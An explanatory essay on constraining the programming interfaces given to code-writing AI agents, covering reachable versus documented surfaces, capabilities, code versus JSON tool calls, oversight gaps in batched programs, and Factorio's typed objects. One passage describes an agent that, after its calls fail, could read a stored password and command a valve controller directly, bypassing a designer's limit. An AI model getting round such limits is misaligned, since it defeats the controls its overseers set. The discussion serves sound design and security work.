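# Designing constrained programming interfaces for code-writing agents

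## What a code-writing agent is given to work with

A code-writing agent is a language model that acts by writing programs. The model receives a task and writes a few lines of code. Separate software called the runtime executes them, and the model reads the output before writing the next few lines. The programs call functions that a human designer has supplied, for instance to move a robot's gripper, search a mailbox or place a machine in a game. These functions, the objects they return and the text that describes them make up the agent's programming interface. Designers constrain such interfaces because the model writes the program and the designer sees it only afterwards, if at all.

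### One turn of the cycle

In an invented example, the designer has written three functions for a greenhouse's automatic watering system. The model receives the description below and the task of checking the tomatoes and watering them if they are dry.

```python
def find_bed(crop: str) -> Bed:
    """Return the bed planted with this crop."""

def read_moisture(bed: Bed) -> float:
    """Return soil moisture, from 0 (dry) to 1 (saturated)."""

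def open_valve(bed: Bed, seconds: int) -> bool:
    """Water the bed for this long. True if the valve opened."""
```

Each of these is a primitive, a function the designer gives the agent as a basic unit of action or observation. The line beginning with `def` is the type signature. A type is a kind of value and determines what a program can sensibly do with it. `str` is text, `int` a whole number, `float` a number with decimals, and `bool` true or false. `Bed` is a type the designer made up. A value of that type is an entity object, which stands for one real bed and has named fields such as `name` and `crop`. The signature lists the arguments, which are the values a program must supply, and gives the type of the return value, which the function hands back, after the arrow. The sentence in triple quotation marks is the docstring, which explains the function in ordinary language. Python does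 not enforce the type labels by itself, so they serve more to inform the model than to restrict the program. If a program passes text where the signature has `Bed`, the call goes ahead until some line inside the function fails on it.

The model might answer with this:

```python
bed = find_bed("tomatoes")
moisture = read_moisture(bed)
if moisture < 0.25:
    open_valve(bed, seconds=90)
print(bed.name, moisture)
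```

The runtime, here a Python interpreter, runs the lines in order. Suppose the sensor reading is 0.18. The valve opens for 90 seconds, and the interpreter prints the name of the bed and the reading. The model receives only that printed line. `open_valve` also returned true or false, but the program never printed that value, so the output doesn't show whether the valve opened. If the last line had contained a misspelled name, the model would have received an error message instead, but the bed would still have been watered. The model then writes another program or declares the task finished. Programmers call this a read-eval-print loop, and *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) puts agents through the same cycle in a factory-building game.

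The five lines are also a composition, a program in which the result or effect of one primitive feeds another. The bed that `find_bed` returns goes into both other calls, and the moisture reading determines whether the valve call happens. Primitives can also affect one another through the physical world. A second `read_moisture` after the watering would return a higher number, although the valve call passed it no value. The interface has no function for watering tomatoes when they are dry, so the model assembled one from the primitives. It could just as easily have assembled a loop that keeps opening the valve until the reading passes 0.25. If the sensor has broken and always returns 0.18, that loop floods the bed using only calls the designer approved.

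### Origins in robotics and games

People represented activities as programs before language models could write them. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that generate code, cites *VirtualHome*, which did this for household chores in 2018. The present approach dates from *Code as Policies*, in which Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a model trained to complete code to write control programs for robots. Their prompt listed the available functions in import statements and gave a handful of example commands, each with the code that carried it out. The model could use functions that were absent from its training data, provided they had meaningful names. When it called a function that did not exist, the system detected this by parsing the program and had the model write the function. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), another survey, credits this work with giving clear form to the idea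 that a generated Python program can itself be the robot's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does. A year later, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to the game Minecraft in *Voyager*. GPT-4 wrote programs using a set of control primitives, then revised them in response to messages from the game (two more planks needed) and errors from the interpreter (no such item as an acacia axe). It kept the programs that worked for reuse. The researchers declined to compare their agent with ones that play from screen pixels because theirs relied on high-level control functions, and part of any such agent's competence comes from its interface. Later systems include CodeAct, presented by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, and the robot controllers Code-BT and GenSwarm.

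### Documented surface and reachable surface

Suppose the greenhouse designer adds two more functions, `close_valve` and `write_log`. The documented surface is what the agent is told about, which is now five functions and the `Bed` type with its fields. Suppose also that the runtime is an ordinary Python interpreter on the greenhouse's office computer. Python's standard library includes functions that open files, start other programs or make network connections, and the model learned about them in training, so it can use them without documentation. The reachable surface is everything the agent's program can call or affect, documented or not. Here it includes every file the user account can read and every machine on the network that accepts a connection.

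This gap can let a program bypass limits that seem secure. Suppose the designer wrote `open_valve` to refuse any watering longer than two minutes. If the valve controller accepts commands over the office network and its password is in a settings file, a program can read the file and command the controller directly, so the two-minute limit has no effect. This can happen without malice, because a model whose calls to `open_valve` keep failing may look for another way to water the tomatoes, as a resourceful engineer would.

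Documented objects can also let an agent reach more than the documentation describes. A `Bed` might have an undocumented field that holds the live database connection the designer's code used to load it. By convention, Python programmers mark such fields as private with a leading underscore, but the interpreter lets any program read them.

Some designers want an agent to be able to use more than what is listed for it. Wang and colleagues see it as one of CodeAct's advantages that an agent can import existing Python packages nobody listed, and Hopkins and colleagues supply the standard library alongside their game functions. This is sensible for a data-analysis agent on a disposable machine, since most of its usefulness comes from the packages.

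Liang and colleagues took the opposite approach, in an early attempt to make the two surfaces match. Before running a generated program, their system checks that it contains no import statements, no special names beginning with two underscores, and no calls to `exec` or `eval`, Python functions that run text as code. The system then runs the program with a dictionary of the functions the program may call and an empty dictionary to store the variables and functions it defines.

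The check blocks the most obvious routes, which may well be enough for a supervised robot arm in a laboratory, but it is a weak security boundary. A list of forbidden constructs covers only the routes its author thought of. Python also adds its built-in functions, including the one that opens files, to any such dictionary unless the caller overrides them. Programs can also use everything in each permitted library. The robot programs could use NumPy, a library for numerical work, which has functions that read and write files.

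### Ambient authority and capabilities

The greenhouse program could read the settings file without being handed it, because it ran under an account with permission to read it. Power that a program has because of where it runs is called ambient authority. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", and compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. File access works this way on Unix and its descendants, including Linux and macOS. A program asks to open a file by name, without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds if the program's account has permission.

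The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable value whose possession gives the right to perform certain actions. It designates a thing and carries the permission to use that thing, both at once. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a doctoral thesis on combining programs that do not trust each other, explains the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
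```

In the first, the command `cp` receives two file names as text, so it must already have the power to open any file the user might name. In the second, the shell (the program that interprets what the user types) opens the two files itself and passes `cat` the open connections, so `cat` needs no other access to the disk. Miller points out that on a real Unix system both commands run with all of the user's authority anyway. But one could take nearly all of that authority away from `cat` without breaking it, and hardly any from `cp`.

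The same choice comes up in the greenhouse. If `open_valve` took the text "bed 7", a program could water any bed it could name. It actually requires a `Bed`, which is a capability only if programs cannot create a `Bed` themselves, and in plain Python they usually can. A less obvious problem is that `find_bed` returns a `Bed` for any crop a program names, so an agent with `find_bed` has access to every bed. To limit the agent to the tomatoes, a designer would put the tomato bed in a variable before the program starts and leave `find_bed` out of the interface.

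### Two aims that pull apart

The designer wants the interface to be expressive enough for the task, including versions of it that nobody has thought of yet. The designer also wants to make it impossible for the agent to write a program that does unacceptable harm. These goals conflict because each function added to make the interface more expressive also increases the number of programs the agent could write, and any of them might be harmful.

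A small example from Liang and colleagues shows the benefit of expressive power. A robot is told to move a Coke can a bit to the right. A planner that picks from a fixed menu of skills can do this only if someone has built a skill for moving things a bit to the right. The code-writing model instead writes a program that grips the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate, moves there and lets go.

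The same researchers measured the benefit on simulated table-top tasks with coloured blocks and bowls. The generated programs succeeded in 80% of trials on multi-step tasks and 62% on tasks that needed precise geometry, using commands and objects that had not appeared in the prompt. A language model that planned in English reached 64% on the multi-step tasks, but its format could not express the geometric ones. CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations, scored about zero on both, although it beat the generated programs by 97% to 89% on familiar geometric tasks. The gain from composition was therefore largest on the tasks the designers had prepared for least, where they also had the least idea what the robot would do. The interface does not indicate that 0.1 is a safer number than 10, and Liang and colleagues concede that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and that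 they cannot tell in advance whether a response will be correct.

The available primitives also limited their robots. No perception function of the time could detect whether a path was bumpy, so no program could respond to a complaint about bumpiness.

Miller had described the general dilemma long before language models, using the card game Solitaire. Run as an ordinary application, Solitaire has all of the user's authority, so it can delete the user's files and search the user's email. Run as an applet, a program confined to a web page, it has almost none and cannot even save the score. His answer is the principle of least authority, under which each program gets only the authority its job requires. He adds that a list of permissions fixed before launch will not achieve this, because what a program needs changes while it runs, and that it is better to grant authority with each request. This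 applies even more to a code-writing agent, because its program does not exist until the task arrives.

Under least authority, the agent would lose access to the settings file, the network and the other beds, but it could still flood the tomato bed. It needs `read_moisture` and `open_valve` on that bed to do its legitimate job, and those two functions are enough to write the loop that drowns the plants. The designer could prevent the flood by replacing `open_valve` with a function that waters up to a target and stops at a safe daily total. But growers sometimes need to soak the soil to wash out accumulated salt, and the new function would prevent that too. The first time a grower asks the agent to do this, the designer will be under pressure to put `open_valve` back.

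## What changes when the agent writes programs instead of single tool calls

An agent can use functions like `find_bed` and `open_valve` without writing programs. In tool calling, the older approach, the model produces a short structured message that names a function and gives its arguments, usually in JSON, a text format for labelled data. Software around the model calls the function and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model reads before producing its next output. A program can make the same calls with the same arguments, but it changes where the intermediate results go and whether they reach the model before the next action.

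### One transcript, two routes

Anthropic's 2025 engineering article *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent asked to download a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attach it to a sales lead in Salesforce, a customer database. The agent reaches both services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. With single tool calls, the model first requests the document, and the whole transcript enters its context. To update the Salesforce record, it must then write the transcript out again in full. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and providers charge by the token. Anthropic estimates that passing the transcript through the model this way could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. The model may also drop or alter lines when copying that much text.

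A program needs only a variable. In simplified Python:

```python
doc = drive.get_document("abc123")
crm.update_record("lead-42", notes=doc.content)
print("Transcript attached")
```

The runtime keeps the transcript in memory as `doc`, and the second line passes it on unchanged, so the model reads only two words of output.

Loops and conditions extend this to larger jobs. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of finding out which of 20 team members overspent their travel budgets. With single calls, more than 2,000 expense items enter the context and the model has to add them up itself. The program loops over the team, adds up each person's expenses in Python, compares the total with their limit and prints the names of the two or three people who exceeded it. But the model has to write the rule `if total > limit` before it has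 seen any expenses. With single calls, it could look at the first person's expenses, notice that half of them were refunds, and change its approach.

### CodeAct, the early evidence

Wang and colleagues designed CodeAct so that the agent acts on its environment only through Python code. They compared this with tool calls written in JSON or a fixed text format, using 17 models from 2023 and earlier. Code might perform better because models have seen so much of it in training, or because it can combine tools, so the researchers ran two tests to separate these explanations.

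One test asked for a single call per task, so there was nothing to combine. The formats scored fairly close together, and the strongest model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, did better with JSON (82.7% correct) than with programs (76.7%). The other test had 82 new tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning, most of which needed several calls to several tools. The same model solved 74.4% of these with programs, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and programs took it about two fewer turns per task. Programs scored best or tied for best in 12 of the 17 models on this test. Most of the open models solved so few tasks in any format that their results are weak evidence, but GPT-4 did better with programs only when tasks needed several calls, which is fairly good evidence that the gain came from combining them.

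### Fourteen newer models

By 2026, models had received much more training in tool calling and could request dozens of independent calls in one JSON message. In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues compared the formats again on 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models. They used 309 tasks from BFCL v4, a standard benchmark of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. To test programs, they turned each function's description into a typed Python stub, a stand-in with the right name and signature, and the model wrote one script that used the stubs. They added three smaller tests, for long chains of calls, many independent calls at once (fan-out), and a context with many descriptions of irrelevant functions.

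Their headline is that programs matched or beat JSON calls in 11 of the 14 models. Averaging their scores over all 14 models gives a less favourable picture:

| Test | Tasks | JSON calls | Programs | Models where programs matched or beat JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark | 309 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 11 |
| Chains of 2 to 20 calls | 52 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 7 |
| Fan-out, 7 to 48 calls | 32 | 96.0% | 98.2% | 13 |
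| Flooded context, 128 functions | 31 | 81.3% | 78.1% | 6 |

Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, lower the main average. Each lost 20 to 27 points with programs because it wrote a backslash and the letter n instead of a line break, and Python rejected any script longer than one line. The experiment ended after one script, so the models could not read the error message and try again, as a code-writing agent normally would. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with programs depends on a model's generation. That fits GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4-mini is newer than GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano, which did not have this problem.

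The other 11 models gained between 0 and 10.6 points. The 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 4 to 5 points either side of each score, and the intervals for the two formats overlap for every model except GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. "Matched or beat" is accurate, but for most of these models the data are too imprecise to tell a small gain from none.

Chaining should favour programs most, because a JSON agent needs another round with the model for each link. Programs finished the chains faster for 13 of the 14 models, but the models split evenly on accuracy. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 80.8% to 96.2%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.5% to 73.1%. Haiku's drop contradicts the paper's statement that all five Anthropic models held level or improved in every test. Patel and colleagues report an 18.8-point advantage for programs on chains of 12 or more calls, but only ten of the 52 tasks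 had chains of 13 or more. The intervals extend 5 to 13 points either side, and the researchers call results for individual models directional.

The fan-out result is clearer at high call counts. Ten models scored 100% with both JSON calls and programs on up to 48 calls. Patel and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 5 with more. Its JSON calls were complete at 70, incomplete in a quarter of cases at 72, and never complete at 100, while its programs still made every call at 100. A loop over 100 items is no longer than a loop over ten. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 JSON calls, so the limit depends on the model.

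Under flooding, average accuracy fell by 2.3 points from 83.6% for JSON and rose by 5.5 points from 72.6% for programs. The paper presents this as robustness, but programs still scored about three points below JSON. Much of the rise came from models that had done badly with programs in the unflooded version. These results are all tentative, given 31 tasks and intervals of 8 to 17 points.

The main limit of the study is that its stubs only return their own arguments. One chaining task asks for the circumference of a circle with radius 7, to use as the side of a square. The model's script calls the circumference function, which returns the radius. The script then computes 2π × 7 itself and passes that number to the second function. This isn't composition, because the second function never uses the first one's result. The model can fill the gap here because it knows how to calculate a circumference,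 but it couldn't supply the contents of a transcript it had never read. The study therefore tests whether models can write correct calls in Python, but not whether they can build programs from what real functions return.

### When the returned values matter

In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) built 12 simulated services, including billing, calendars and customer records, with 42 tools whose results feed later calls. Three openly available models each attempted 119 tasks, and a checker inspected the final state of the simulated world instead of the model's account of it. Rai decided on the main analysis before running the test. In an extension, he removed the hand-written notes describing what each tool returns, such as its named fields.

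| Model | Single calls | Programs | Programs without notes on returned values | Tokens per task, single calls / programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 26,602 / 4,362 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 16,779 / 5,112 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 74,608 / 7,553 |

The gains in success are clear for Qwen and Nemotron, but for Gemma the interval includes zero. The notes on return values matter because a program has to name the field it will use before the result exists, while a model making single calls can read the result first and then pick out what it needs. Without the notes, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with programs than with single calls, so a comparison of the two formats partly measures how well the designer described the return values.

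The best evidence so far on real composition comes from one independent researcher, who wrote the simulated world, the tasks and the notes himself. The 119 tasks are variations on 21 templates, and the simulated tools return results instantly.

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) used less artificial tasks, from a benchmark with ten working MCP servers, the programs that offer tools over the protocol. Three language-model judges scored the results. Agents that wrote programs used fewer tokens, less time and fewer turns than agents making single calls, with similar quality in most settings. They did worse on some tasks that spanned three servers, typically because the model had left out a conditional branch when it wrote the program. An agent making single calls could look at the unexpected result and try something else. Single calls also did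 better on some open-ended tasks, such as gathering and summarising text from Wikipedia or Reddit, where the agent can't easily state in advance what counts as relevant.

Coding agents can also cost less to run, with little change in success, when they act only by running code. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026), in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, replaced the usual file-editing and search tools in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with a single tool that runs code. Success rates stayed within three percentage points. Cost fell by 24.6% for Claude Code on computation tasks and by 19.9% for Codex on repairs to existing software, while the other two combinations of agent and task showed no significant difference in cost. The agents with the usual tools could already run shell commands, so this is a weaker contrast than one between programs and JSON calls.

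### Code Mode's generated interfaces

A designer who already has MCP tools need not write a programming interface by hand. Varda and Pai, in *Code Mode*, describe how Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, generates one. An MCP server publishes a schema for each tool, a machine-readable description of its name, purpose and arguments. Cloudflare's software fetches the schemas and converts them into TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type labels. If the greenhouse had an MCP server, the output would look something like this:

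```typescript
interface ReadMoistureInput {
  /** Name of the bed to measure */
  bed: string;
}
interface ReadMoistureOutput {
  [key: string]: any;
}
declare const codemode: {
  /** Return soil moisture, from 0 (dry) to 1 (saturated). */
  read_moisture: (input: ReadMoistureInput)
    => Promise<ReadMoistureOutput>;
};
```

Each tool becomes a function on an object called `codemode`. The schema's descriptions become comments, and its argument list becomes an input type. `Promise` means the value arrives later, once the server answers. The software puts this text into the model's context and gives the model a single tool, which runs TypeScript code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. When the code calls `read_moisture`, the sandbox passes the request out to software that forwards it to the right server. Whatever the code prints goes back to the model.

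Varda and Pai claim that agents can handle more tools, and more complicated ones, in this form. They suggest this is because models have seen millions of real programs but only contrived examples of tool calls. The claim comes from a developer about its own product, and the article contains no measurements. The explanation is plausible for some models, but GPT-4's better JSON score in the CodeAct single-call test and the mixed results of Patel and colleagues count against it as a general rule.

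The generated types can also omit the structure of a tool's output. In Cloudflare's example, as in the greenhouse version, the output type permits any field with any value. The types specify what to pass to `read_moisture` but not whether the result is in a field called `moisture`, `value` or `reading`. An MCP server can declare the shape of its outputs. When it doesn't, many programs will rely on guessed field names, and Rai's results suggest that weaker models guess badly.

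### From 150,000 tokens to 2,000

Anthropic's article describes a similar design, with one TypeScript file per tool. The agent looks through the folders and opens only the files it needs. Anthropic says this reduces token use by 98.7% in an illustrative case, from 150,000 to 2,000. Yang and colleagues point out that neither Anthropic's article nor Cloudflare's reports a benchmark. The software developer Simon Willison liked the idea but noted that Anthropic had supplied no code to run.

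Anthropic also attributes the figure to loading tool descriptions on demand, which an agent that makes single calls can do too, so it should not be read as the saving from writing programs. The company's later product announcement describes a search tool that loads descriptions this way with ordinary tool calls, reducing the context used before work starts from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. The announcement separately reports that calling tools from programs reduced token use on complex research tasks from 43,588 to 27,297, or 37%. That reduction is also unverified, but it is a more realistic guide to what composition saves on such work. Rai's savings of 70 to 90% fall between this 37% and the first figure, and his program-writing agents also looked up tool descriptions on demand.

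### Actions that nobody inspects in between

With single calls, the model reads each result before it asks for the next dependent action, and a person watching can stop it there. One program can run hundreds of actions without that pause. In another example from Anthropic's article, an agent copies contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, one record per row. Suppose someone has swapped the phone and email columns. An agent making single calls has a fair chance of noticing when it writes a phone number into the email field of the first record, but a program would overwrite every record before the model reads any results.

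The program then prints the number of rows in the spreadsheet as the number of leads updated. If the update function signals failure through its return value, as `open_valve` does, the program would print the same message even if every update had failed. Another example waits for a Slack message by checking the channel every five seconds, with no limit on the number of checks. If the message never comes, the loop runs until something outside the program stops it.

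Rerunning a program that failed halfway can repeat actions it had already completed. Suppose a script meant to email 2,000 customers crashes after 600. If the model corrects the faulty line and submits the whole script again, those 600 people receive the email twice. Felendler and colleagues observe that an agent working through programs regenerates and reruns them automatically, whereas step-by-step calling lets a person intervene between failed attempts.

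Programs can keep intermediate data away from the model, which Anthropic presents as a gain in privacy because customers' addresses can go from one system to another without the model reading them. This may also protect the agent from prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document for the model to obey. In a small pilot by Rai, such attacks succeeded in 14.8% of runs with single calls and 9.3% with programs, a difference that could be due to chance. But a model that never reads a transcript can't notice that it belongs to another customer, or that it contains remarks the customer was never meant to see. Anthropic advises against programs for tasks where the model should reason about all the intermediate results, but a designer often can't tell beforehand which result would have made the model stop.

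A person could read the program before it runs and would see more of the plan than in a single call. But expressions in the program like `doc.content` and `row.email` have no values until it runs. The program's length also doesn't indicate how much it will do, because the same three-line loop can send one message or ten thousand.

The designer's software can still examine each call as it happens. In Anthropic's implementation, the script pauses whenever it calls a tool, and the developer's program receives the request and supplies the result. The model stays idle throughout. That pause is a natural place to require approval, but a person who has to approve 2,000 record updates one at a time will soon stop reading them.

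## Typed objects as return values: the Factorio interface step by step

In Factorio, a player digs ore, smelts it into metal and builds machines that turn the metal into parts. Conveyor belts and small mechanical arms called inserters carry items between the machines. In the Factorio Learning Environment, which Hopkins and colleagues released in March 2025, an agent plays by calling Python functions instead of using a mouse and screen. The functions return objects that describe drills, furnaces and chests. The prompt lists the fields of these objects in advance, and the agent builds factories by passing those fields from one call to the next.

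### Methods and types

The paper's appendix describes 23 methods (its term for the primitives), although the agents' prompt mentions 27. Ten of the 23 are queries, such as `nearest`, which finds the closest ore or machine, and `get_entities`, which lists the machines within a given distance. The other 13 are actions, such as `place_entity`, which puts down a machine from the player's inventory, and `connect_entities`, which lays belts, pipes or power lines between two things. Every method has typed arguments and a typed result. Eight return an entity object or a list of them, and the rest return positions, item counts, recipes and other small values.

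All the machines share a parent type, `Entity`. Shortened, its definition and that of one subtype look like this:

```python
class Entity:
    name: str
    position: Position
    direction: Direction
    status: EntityStatus
    warnings: list[str]

class MiningDrill(Entity):
    drop_position: Position
    resources: list[Ingredient]
```

A subtype has all the fields of its parent and adds others. A `MiningDrill` has a position and a status like any other machine, plus a `drop_position`, the spot where it deposits the ore. Electric drills are a further subtype with a number identifying their power network. Furnaces have fields for what is waiting to be smelted and what is finished, and assembling machines have one for their current recipe. The `status` field takes one of about 30 fixed values, such as working, no power, no fuel or full output.

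### The two rules

Hopkins and colleagues describe what a program does with two rules. The first covers method calls:

```
exec : M × G → G′ × T
```

M is the set of valid method calls, G the set of possible game states and T the set of typed values. Running a call in some game state produces a new game state, G′, and a typed value. If the call is a query, the new state is the same as the old one. The second rule covers assignment:

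```
declare : V × T × C → C′
```

V is the set of variable names. C is the namespace, the interpreter's record of which value each name refers to. Assigning a value to a name produces a new namespace, C′, and does not change the game.

It follows that no method can update a variable. If a program puts coal into a boiler, the coal goes in, but the variable `boiler` still holds the description from before. `insert_item` returns a fresh description, which the program has to store itself:

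```python
boiler = insert_item(Prototype.Coal, boiler, quantity=20)
```

If the model leaves out `boiler =`, nothing fails at that line. Any later line that reads `boiler.fuel` will find the old amount.

The rules are simplified. Python programs can also change the namespace by defining functions or importing modules, and `drills.append(drill)` changes a stored list without any assignment. The first rule also leaves out time. Drills keep digging and furnaces run out of fuel while no method is running, and the interface includes a `sleep` method so programs can wait for them.

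### A drill and a chest, line by line

The paper's first example program sets up a simple iron mine. Here it is with a stray bracket removed and with a drill type that the interface actually includes:

```python
drill = place_entity(
    Prototype.ElectricMiningDrill,
    position=nearest(Resource.IronOre),
    direction=Direction.NORTH)
chest = place_entity_next_to(
    Prototype.IronChest,
    reference_position=drill.drop_position,
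    direction=Direction.SOUTH)
assert drill.status == EntityStatus.WORKING
print(get_entities())
```

Python evaluates the innermost call first, so the steps happen in this order:

| Step | Value | Game | Namespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| `nearest(...)` | a `Position` | unchanged | unchanged |
| `place_entity(...)` | an `ElectricMiningDrill` | a drill appears | unchanged |
| `drill =` | | unchanged | gains `drill` |
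| `drill.drop_position` | a `Position` | unchanged | unchanged |
| `place_entity_next_to(...)` | a `Chest` | a chest appears | unchanged |
| `chest =` | | unchanged | gains `chest` |
| `assert ...` | true, or the program stops | unchanged | unchanged |
| `get_entities()` | a list of entities | unchanged | unchanged |

`print` then turns the list into text for the model to read. The program doesn't assign the list to a variable, so a later program would have to call `get_entities` again.

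The code passes the ore's position straight from `nearest` into `place_entity`, and the drill's `drop_position` into the call that places the chest. The model could write `drop_position` without knowing where the drill would end up. In a log elsewhere in the paper, an electric drill facing north has its centre at x = −11.5, y = 19.5 and its `drop_position` two tiles north, at x = −11.5, y = 17.5. The drill object includes this position, so the model doesn't have to calculate it.

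Judging by those numbers, the example probably contains a mistake. The drill covers three tiles by three, so the tile just south of its drop position is part of the drill, and the program as written puts the chest on top of it. The natural fix would be to place the chest at `drill.drop_position`. Both versions are correctly typed, because the type only guarantees that the argument is a position. Hopkins and colleagues report that the agents often made errors of this kind, including placing machines on top of each other, leaving no room for connections, and putting inserters in the wrong place.

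### The same program with text

Suppose instead that `place_entity` returned a sentence. The program would have to dig the coordinates out of it:

```python
reply = place_entity("electric-mining-drill", ...)
# "Placed drill at x=-11.5 y=19.5. Output at x=-11.5 y=17.5."
found = re.search(r"Output at x=(\S+) y=(\S+)\.", reply)
x, y = float(found[1]), float(found[2])
```

This works if the model correctly guesses the wording of a sentence it has not seen, and it breaks when the sentence for a furnace is worded differently. To avoid guessing, the model could end the program after the first call, read the sentence and type the coordinates into a second program. That takes another turn for each call that depends on an earlier result, which amounts to single tool calling in Python syntax. The model could also calculate the drop position from the drill's size and direction, but models were poor at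 this kind of geometry.

A plain dictionary of labelled values would also remove most of the parsing, but other methods accept a typed object directly. To join a pump to a boiler, an agent writes `connect_entities(offshore_pump, boiler, Prototype.Pipe)`, and the method finds a route between them. With only text or bare coordinates, the program would first have to work out where a pipe can attach to each machine.

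The model reads only what the program prints, so the designer has to give each object fields for the program to use and a printed description for the model to read.

### What each field adds

Some of the fields, with programs that depend on them:

| Field | What a program can do with it |
|---|---|
| `position` | sort machines from west to east, or build beside one |
| `drop_position`, `pickup_position` | line up an inserter between a furnace and a belt |
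| `status` | find every furnace that has run out of ore and refill only those |
| `furnace_result`, `inventory` | empty whichever furnace or chest holds the most |
| `electrical_id` | check whether a drill and a generator share a power network |
| `ingredients`, on a recipe | look up each ingredient's own recipe in turn and total the raw materials |

A program can pass an object's field to any method that accepts the field's type. Thirteen of the 23 methods accept a `Position`, so once drills have a `drop_position`, a program can walk there, search for machines around it or run a pipe to it. The interface allows all of these combinations, though most are pointless.

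A position field is mostly a convenience, because a program can also create its own positions. In one published run, an agent writes `Position(x=15.5, y=90.0)` to build well away from its furnaces. Removing `drop_position` would make chests harder to place correctly, but it wouldn't put any part of the map off limits. `electrical_id` is different, because a program can't learn anything about a real power network by making up its number. For each field, a designer therefore has to ask whether the program could produce the value without it.

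An added method can have a larger effect, because it applies to every object the agent can already obtain. `pickup_entity` removes a machine from the map, and agents need it for ordinary repairs, such as clearing a chest that blocks a belt. `get_entities` searches up to 1,000 tiles around by default. With both methods, a program can loop over the whole factory and dismantle it:

```python
for machine in get_entities():
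    pickup_entity(machine)
```

### Snapshots and stale checks

Entity objects in this interface are snapshots that record a machine's state at the moment of the query and never update. In the mining program, the `assert` line tests the variable `drill`, which holds the description that `place_entity` returned when the drill had no electricity. The assertion should therefore fail and stop the program. If the model adds a generator and power lines before the assertion, the drill starts working, but the assertion still fails because `drill` contains the old status. A worse error would occur if the program had stored the drill while it was working, because the assertion would then keep passing after the power failed.

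The repair is to query again before checking. After building a steam engine, a program in the notes that Hopkins and colleagues published with version 0.3.0 waits five seconds, fetches the engine again and only then tests whether it has any energy. The same repair for the drill looks like this:

```python
drill = get_entity(
    Prototype.ElectricMiningDrill, drill.position)
assert drill.status == EntityStatus.WORKING
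```

The call to `get_entity` gets a new snapshot of the drill using the position stored in the old one. This is safe because a drill stays where it is until someone removes it, but its status can change within seconds. The same object can therefore have some fields that are still reliable and others that are out of date, and its type doesn't indicate which are which. A designer could add the query time as a field, which would at least let a program reject readings older than a few seconds.

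Snapshots get more dangerous as a run gets longer. Variables last for the whole episode, which runs to 5,000 steps in the open-ended version of the game, but the agent's software replaces everything more than 32 steps old with a 1,024-token summary. A variable can easily outlast the text that recorded its creation, leaving the model with only a name such as `main_drill` to go by. Hopkins and colleagues blanked out old printed lists of machines so that the model would not rely on them, but this left the variables unchanged.

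Even a fresh query can be out of date by the time the program acts on it. For example, another player may build on a tile after `can_place_entity` reports that it is free but before the program calls `place_entity`. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error, and it can occur wherever anything besides the program can change the world. The Factorio Learning Environment's *Multi-Agent Factorio* (2025) introduced a second version of the environment, in which several agents shared a map. They took turns, so no agent could change the map while another's program was running. The developers still found that agents struggled to account for each other's actions, which led to errors that were hard to recover from.

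Querying again just before acting shortens the gap, but closing it requires an action that does its own checking. `extract_item` returns the number of items it took, so a program need not trust an earlier count. In one run from version 0.3.0, an agent asks for 351 iron plates from a chest, presumably because it read that number in an earlier printout, and then prints the number it received. The greenhouse equivalent would be a function that reads the moisture and opens the valve only if the bed is still dry, in one step on the valve controller. Such functions are safer but more specialised, so an agent can do less with them.

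### Live references and objects that act

A designer could have avoided stale objects by returning live references. A live reference looks like the same object, but the software fetches the current value each time the program reads a field. `drill.status` would then always be up to date, and the assertion would work as its author probably intended.

That freshness has costs. Hopkins and colleagues measured an average of 68 operations per second through the Python interpreter, on a laptop. Suppose a program reads two fields from each of 200 machines. With snapshots, one `get_entities` call fetches everything. With live references it takes 400 requests, or about six seconds at that average rate, and the first machine may have changed by the time the program reaches the last. Comparing before and after also gets harder, because a program has to copy a live value in order to remember it. Two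 reads on neighbouring lines can disagree:

```python
if bed.moisture < 0.25:
    print(bed.moisture)
```

With a live `bed`, this can print 0.31. A live reference also has nothing to refer to once its object is removed. The agent that took the 351 plates then picked up the chest and printed `chest1.position` to report where the chest had been, which worked because `chest1` was a snapshot. Live references don't prevent time-of-check errors either, since the world can change between reading a field and acting on it.

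The third possibility is an object whose methods perform actions, often called a handle. In Factorio's interface, entity objects hold data and separate functions perform the actions, as in `rotate_entity(inserter, Direction.LEFT)`. With a handle, the program would write `inserter.rotate(Direction.LEFT)`. Handles can also limit which machines a program can act on. Any program that can call `rotate_entity` can rotate any machine it can describe. If rotation exists only as a method on the handle, and programs can't forge handles, then a program can't rotate an inserter without its handle, which makes the handle a capability. A designer can combine the designs, for instance by giving a handle a `read()` method that returns a snapshot. The program can then act on that one machine, and each reading it stores is clearly from a particular moment.

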